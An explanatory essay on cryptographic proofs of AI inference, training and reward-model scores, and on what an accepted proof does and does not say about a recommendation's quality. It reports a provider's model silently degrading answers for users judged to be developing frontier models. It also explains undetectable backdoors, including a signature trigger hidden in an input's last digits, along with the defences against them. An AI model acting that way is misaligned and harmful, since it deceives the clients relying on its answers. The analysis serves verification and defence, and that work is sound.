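These times are sums of benchmarks for individual operations on artificial data, so a complete proof could take longer. The 13-billion-parameter model takes 0.26 seconds per token, so a test with 1,000 such texts would take about 36 hours. The time per token is about 11 times as long as Sable takes for a model with 32 billion parameters, although Sable doesn't hide the weights and ran on a newer GPU.

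A proven test score doesn't show how the developer trained the model. The proof would be equally valid if the model had learned from copyrighted books, stolen data or another company's model.

### Audits of secret data

A rightsholder may want to know whether a model was trained on their pictures. The provider could commit to a dataset without those pictures but train the model on a different one. ZkAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, rules this out in two stages.

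In the first stage, the provider commits to its dataset and proves every training step. A public random number determines the order of the examples, so the provider can't search for an order that gives the model a particular bias. Training starts from random or public weights. In the second stage, an outsider asks for a function of the data and the weights, and the provider publishes the result with a proof that uses the same commitments as the training proof.

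Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested integer training on three image datasets. It reduced accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, for example from 80.4% to 79.7% on pictures of flowers. They estimate that proving a full training run can cost as little as $282 while reducing accuracy by at most one percentage point. The table gives their prices for four audits.

| Audit | Data | Price |
|---|---|---|
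| Where an item ranks, to within 5 percentage points | Film ratings | $0.42 |
| Where an item ranks, to within 1 percentage point | Film ratings | $10.59 |
| How recommendations change if the training changes | Film ratings | $8,456 |
| Whether any training image resembles a protected one | 1,020 flower pictures | $108 |

The ranking audits would help the author of post D in the earlier feed example. They estimate what share of other items the model scores below D, so the author can tell whether the platform shows D less often than its model recommends. One audit samples 600 random items and the other 14,979, which corresponds to 90% confidence under the bound that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use. The third audit is expensive because the provider has to prove training twice.

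ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture, and it doesn't protect against manipulated data. Suppose the provider adds 500 invented examples in which closing the northern depot was a success. The training proof would still be valid, and the audit for protected images wouldn't detect the invented examples. An auditor would have to suspect the manipulation and ask for an audit function that detects it.

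These audits suit occasional questions better than constant monitoring, as *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) also concludes.

### Proving the marks of a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that scores replies. Developers use the scores to train language models, and companies can use them to rank or pay for work. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a marketplace that pays workers based on these scores. If a worker disputes a payment, the score alone doesn't show whether the reward model's provider substituted a cheaper model or sent the score for someone else's reply.

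In VRMaaS, the provider returns each score with a proof that covers the committed weights, the request's identifier, the number format and the verifier version. In a test with two small models, a generic inference proof stayed valid after six kinds of substitution in this information, such as attaching the score to another request, while the VRMaaS checks rejected all six.

Liao and colleagues tested reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on texts of 128 to 1,024 tokens. Generating a complete proof took 49.8 to 206.1 seconds, and checking one took 1.94 to 5.11 seconds. The integer version agreed with the original on which of two replies was better in 93.5% to 99% of pairs. The disagreements matter if the winner gets paid.

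The proof also doesn't cover the conversion of the text into the numbers that represent it inside the model. It starts from those numbers, so a provider that does the conversion itself could score a different reply unless somebody checks this step separately.

Proofs of a reward model's scores could also remove the need for human markers in a test with long answers. The provider would prove that the tested model produced each answer, then prove the reward model's score for it. At the speeds above, proving 1,000 scores would take 14 to 57 hours, plus the time to prove the answers. But the result would only be as good as the reward model, and Liao and colleagues don't claim to prove that it is well trained or unbiased.

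For the freight company, a proven test score is more useful than a training proof. If the score and the depot recommendation come with proofs for the same commitment, the company knows that the model that advised it also got 900 of 1,000 fresh questions right. The model may still have hidden behaviour that the test missed. A training proof shows which data and program produced the weights. That answers the rightsholder's question, but the company would still need a test to find out whether the model gives good advice.

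## What an accepted proof says about the quality of a recommendation

According to UA.News, a company could use FlashProve to confirm that the relevant AI model had approved its business plan. *Anthropic Develops FlashProve to Verify the Identity of AI Models* also mentions reports and recommendations. Such a proof shows which model produced the output, but people who hear that a leading model "approved" a plan will probably take this as evidence that the plan is good.

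The freight company could present a proof of this kind to its bank. It describes the plan to close the northern depot in about 750 words, which should fit within FlashProve's 1,024 tokens, and asks the model to answer "yes" if the plan is sound and "no" if it isn't. The model answers "yes", and the bank accepts the proof. The bank then knows that y = F(x), where F is the committed model, x is the text and y is "yes". To conclude that the plan is sound, it needs three further premises:

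- F does well on inputs like x.
- x is true and complete.
- F's objective is the bank's objective, so F approves the plans that the bank would want it to approve.

F may do badly on business plans because it approves too many of them. For example, if F reviews 200 plans, half of them sound, and approves 90 sound plans and 60 unsound ones, an approval raises the probability that a plan is sound only from 50% to 60% (90 of 150). If it approved just 10 unsound plans, an approval would raise the probability to 90%. If it approved every plan, the probability would stay at 50%, and the proof would be just as valid.

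The text may also be false or incomplete. Suppose the plan relies on the southern depot's lease running until 2034, but the landlord has already given notice. F's answer may be right for the plan as written. The bank can read the prompt and would notice a leading question, but it can't tell from the proof what the company left out.

Finally, the company may have asked F a question that the bank doesn't care about. If it asked whether the closure would save money within two years, "yes" may be correct. But the bank wants to know whether the company can repay a loan over ten years, and by then the southern depot may be too small.

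If the bank is 90% sure of each of the three premises, and its doubts about them are independent, it can be about 73% sure that all three hold. The proof adds more when the bank trusted the provider less. It raises the bank's confidence in the whole argument from 69% to 73% if the bank was already 95% sure that the advertised model gave the answer, and from 44% to 73% if the bank was only 60% sure.

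Writing about FlashProve, Ticong likewise says that after a successful identity check, a business still has to evaluate accuracy, safety and suitability for the task. In the blog post *verifiable ai inference*, vrypan (2026) argues that a proof's value depends on trust in the model. People who already trust an AI agent to do a job, such as reviewing code, can have it done once and reuse the result. One proof could also serve ten banks that trust the model's judgement of business plans, but a bank that doesn't trust it would learn only what the model answered.

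### What a proof adds when the model is good

Provenance is evidence of quality if the model has a good record and the provider might not use it. Suppose the advertised model is right 90% of the time, and the provider secretly sends 40% of requests to a cheaper model that is right 70% of the time. The service is then right

0.6 · 90% + 0.4 · 70% = 82%

of the time. With a proof for every answer, the provider can't substitute the weaker model, and the service is right 90% of the time.

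For 1,000 questions, the proofs reduce the expected number of wrong answers from 180 to 100. At the 6.4 cents per proof calculated earlier for Sable, they cost $64, or 80 cents for each wrong answer avoided. If the client thinks the provider has only a one in ten chance of cheating in this way, the expected cost rises to $8 per wrong answer avoided, which is cheap for decisions about depots but expensive for lunch suggestions.

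If an advertised model produces 1,000 answers, each with a proof, and 100 of the answers are wrong, the proofs don't show which ones. All 1,000 proofs are valid because the advertised model produced every answer.

A client could also mark the answers to look for substitution. Marking about 100 answers would give it an 80% chance of noticing a drop in accuracy from 90% to 82%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. But many recommendations can't be marked this way because nobody ever finds out the right answer. For example, a company that closes one depot doesn't learn how it would have done by closing the other. According to PYMNTS, Anthropic considers the output alone an unreliable guide to which model wrote it, even when the responses are good.

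UA.News mentions that a laboratory could also secretly substitute a more expensive model to inflate its performance figures. Clients would then see a 90% test score from a model they never get. Proving the test answers and the answers clients receive against the same commitment prevents this.

A provider can also make a model's answers worse without replacing the model. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes a case from June 2026. Anthropic disclosed in the system card for its model Fable that the system would silently degrade answers if a classifier detected that someone was using the model to develop frontier language models. The possible methods included changing the prompt, adding "steering vectors" to the model's internal values and making small changes to its weights. After public criticism, Anthropic switched to visibly routing such requests to an older model.

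Forethought argues that a company could use the same techniques against a demographic group, a political party or a single person, and that outsiders would find this very hard to detect. Average scores would barely change. If a provider gave one client in 1,000 only wrong answers, its average would fall from 90% to 89.91%.

A proof for each answer would protect that one client if the commitment covers the ordinary model and the client can see the whole prompt. Added text would change x, steering vectors would make the computation violate the equations of F, and altered weights would not match the commitment. But a provider could also commit to a system that includes the classifier and the degraded mode, and its proofs would then be valid for the degraded answers too. Forethought therefore proposes that companies publish a "system spec" covering everything they run, not only the trained model,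 and expects third-party verification to follow these voluntary pledges.

### Valid proofs with no evidence of quality

A model can score 90% on a test and still fail every question of a rare kind, such as 10 questions out of 1,000 about depots that store chemicals. If the freight company stores chemicals, a proof that its answer came from the model with this score could mislead it.

A provider can also run a mediocre procedure faithfully. For example, F could hash the client's nonce and recommend closing the northern depot if the result is even and the southern one if it is odd. The provider can prove this with very little computation, and the proof is fully sound, but the recommendation is no better than choosing a depot at random.

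Clients who treat a proof as a sign of quality may therefore choose the worse service. In the substitution example, the provider that cheats on 40% of requests is still right 82% of the time. An honest competitor that offers only the weaker model, with a proof for every answer, is right 70% of the time. A client that knows these figures and cares only about right answers should choose the dishonest provider. In practice the client probably doesn't know them, and the dishonest provider could start cheating on more requests at any time.

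### Behaviour that tests can't find

Even a large test on suitable questions can miss deliberately hidden behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount. The company can then sell this service to applicants. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the model from an honestly trained one.

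One kind of backdoor works for any model and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model treats some low-order digits of the input as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the key holder wants, and otherwise it answers as before. If a random input passes the check with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, the chance that a billion random tests include a trigger is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. Without the key, even someone who can query both the original and the altered model can't feasibly find an input on which they differ. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), this construction requires only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

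This backdoor is hidden from people who can only query the model, but someone who reads the weights might find the part that checks signatures. The other kind stays hidden even from someone who reads the weights and the training data, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove this only for two simple training methods, random Fourier features and a method for training networks with a single hidden layer. To plant it, the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. The guarantee relies on the assumed difficulty of certain lattice problems for the first method and of finding a faint pattern planted in random data for the second.

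A client of a model with secret weights can only query it, so the signature-based backdoor is the relevant one, though the provider would have to fit the signature check into the declared architecture. Suppose the southern depot's landlord has bought a key to the backdoor. The landlord quotes a monthly rent of $18,250.37 instead of $18,250.40, and the model recommends keeping the southern depot. The proof that F produced this recommendation is valid because the committed F includes the backdoor. The proof that F answered 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly is valid for the same reason.

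The theorem shows that a provider could build such a model, not that any provider has. The attack also needs someone who holds the key and can influence the input, so a company that uses only its own figures is safer than one that copies in quotes from outsiders.

Proofs of training offer limited protection against backdoors. Some backdoors tamper only with the random numbers used in training, so a proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data would be valid for the backdoored model too. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them correctly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together. They consider it a more serious limit that most clients pay for the provider's expertise as well as computing power, and so leave the design of the training procedure to the provider.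 A client that only rents computing power can prescribe the procedure and demand a proof that the provider followed it.

### Replies to the theorem

Two of the same researchers later showed that a client can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. Their methods build on an older trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, and someone has sabotaged its answer to 27 + 35. The user picks a random number, say 58, and asks for three other results:

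- 27 + 58 = 85
- 35 − 58 = 77 (since −23 and 77 are equal modulo 100)
- 85 + 77 = 62

The result is 27 + 35, but the user never asked for that sum. If the program is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, all three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result then makes an error very unlikely.

This works because addition has a simple structure that connects the answer for one input to the answers for others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues need a similar structure in the true answers. They prove results for cases where those answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. They assume nothing about the model except what the user can check directly. Shipping costs might be nearly linear in distance and weight, so this could work for a model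 that predicts them, but nobody knows of such a structure for choosing which depot to close.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers whose method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. If the defender has unlimited computing power, defending against them is exactly as hard as learning the function. With limited computing power, defence is strictly easier than learning, but it becomes impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can understand how it works. Researchers have also extended the backdoors that stay hidden from anyone reading the weights to a class of neural networks and language models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* notes that cryptographers believe one form of obfuscation, indistinguishability obfuscation,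 is possible, but that the known constructions are still far from practical.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more reassuring result about attackers who can only mislabel training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model when to misbehave, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the trigger rule as well. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. The attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together as the number of examples grew when the key was simple, but both stayed at chance when the key was hard to recover.

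The defender needs the model's weights and examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor. The examples might come from testers who attack the model or from an investigation after an incident. Kaneko's result also doesn't apply to a provider that writes the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers. It therefore helps an honest provider worried about poisoned data more than a client worried about the provider.

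The freight company could round every figure to the nearest $100 before asking, which would destroy a signature hidden in the cents. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyse a related defence that adds random noise to the input. It works only if the noise is larger than the key holder's changes, and a provider that expects this defence can plan around it. Rounding also wouldn't remove a trigger based on the spelling of an address, such as "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street", an example given by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues.

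### The same rule for everyone

A proof can be useful even if nobody knows how good the rule is. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, use the term procedural regularity for decisions made under an announced set of rules applied consistently in each case. They point out that publishing a rule doesn't show that officials used it. Someone the tax authority picks for an audit may still wonder whether the rule selected them or an official singled them out. The authority may also have good reasons not to publish the whole rule, since tax cheats could use it to avoid audits.

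Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs address both problems. Suppose a bank publishes a commitment to its loan model, then decides on applications from 500 freight companies and sends each company a proof of the decision on its application. Each company checks its proof against the same commitment, so it knows that the bank used the same model for its competitors, if they also received valid proofs. The companies don't have to see each other's accounts, and a bank employee can't change the model's answer to help a friend.

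Kroll and colleagues say that regularity doesn't guarantee good policy and that sound reasoning is "a separate challenge". They also describe how to extend the techniques to some substantive requirements, such as proving that a credit decision ignored the applicant's race.

Still, such proofs can lend authority to a bad rule. Pauline Kim's *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), a legal response to Kroll and colleagues, argues that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes instead of the code. For example, a bank might lend only to companies that have held an account for ten years. Suppose 70 of 100 companies with long-established owners qualify, but only 5 of 100 whose owners immigrated recently do. The bank can prove that it followed the rule in all 125 refusals and that the rule didn't use the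 owners' origin. An applicant who complains about the rule may get a valid proof in reply and wrongly conclude that the refusal was justified.

Secret rules make the problem worse. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a record-keeping system for government access to encrypted data. The public could verify that the records comply with the rules while both stay secret. This would make it harder for officials to break the rules, but the public still couldn't judge whether the rules were good.

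The reply to this objection is that regularity makes a rule easier to investigate. A 2016 summary of the work on a law blog, *accountable algorithms*, describes regularity as the basis for finding out whether a system discriminates or breaks the law. If the bank used one rule for all 500 applications, an investigator can treat the decisions as 500 observations of that rule and compare refusal rates between groups. If the bank could have switched rules between applicants, a pattern in the decisions would be much harder to explain. The commitment also prevents the bank from replacing the rule after a complaint, so a court that orders the bank to open the commitment gets the rule the bank used.

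This reply is convincing only if somebody has the power to examine the rule and change it. In the abstract of a talk also called *Accountable Algorithms*, cryptography secures the technical properties, and political, legal or social oversight uses the evidence. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, another talk abstract, adds that technology supports fairness only alongside good organisational practice. Enter.co describes a use in which a regulator would require a company to prove that it serves only approved models. The regulator would judge the models, and the proofs would show that every answer came from one it had approved. If a rule is secret and no outsider may review it, the proofs make officials more credible without giving anyone a way to correct a bad rule.

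### Conviction without understanding

An accepted proof shows that F computed the answer, but not why the answer is right. An optimality certificate gives more insight. In the trip-planning example, it shows which limits rule out a better plan, and the company can use it to work out what another driver would be worth. A proof that a language model recommended closing the northern depot contains no such information.

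If the company asked the model to explain its recommendation, the proof would cover the explanation too, but it would show only that F produced that text. If the explanation is that the northern depot should close because its roof needs replacing, the proof doesn't establish that the roof is in bad condition, or that the model would have recommended something else if it weren't. The company can check the roof's condition by having someone inspect it.

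The company can also find out what the recommendation depends on by changing one fact at a time. With five important facts, it needs six proofs, one for the original question and one for each variation, which would cost about 38 cents in total at Sable's price for a 4,096-token text. If the model still recommends closing the northern depot when the description says that the roof is new, the roof was probably not the reason. The company learns how F responds to the facts, though F may still respond to them badly.

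Most of this lack of understanding would remain without the cryptography. Kroll and colleagues note that non-experts can't read source code and that experts often struggle to predict what a program will do by reading it. In machine learning, the code specifies only how the system learns, and the decision rule comes from the data, sometimes in ways that nobody can explain. A depot manager couldn't work out from all 400 billion published weights of Llama 4 Maverick why the model recommended one site. Kroll and colleagues add that even full disclosure of how a computer reached a decision may not help the person affected, since most people aren't equipped to review it.

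People often rely on results they don't understand, such as a blood test, because the method has a track record on many similar cases. They can trust a model that has made thousands of delivery-time forecasts for the same reason, and a proof lets the client confirm that a new forecast came from that model. Closing a depot is a rarer decision, and the company may never find out whether it chose correctly. In that case, reasons its managers can check, such as those about the lease, the roof and the number of deliveries, are better evidence for the recommendation than the identity of the model that made it.
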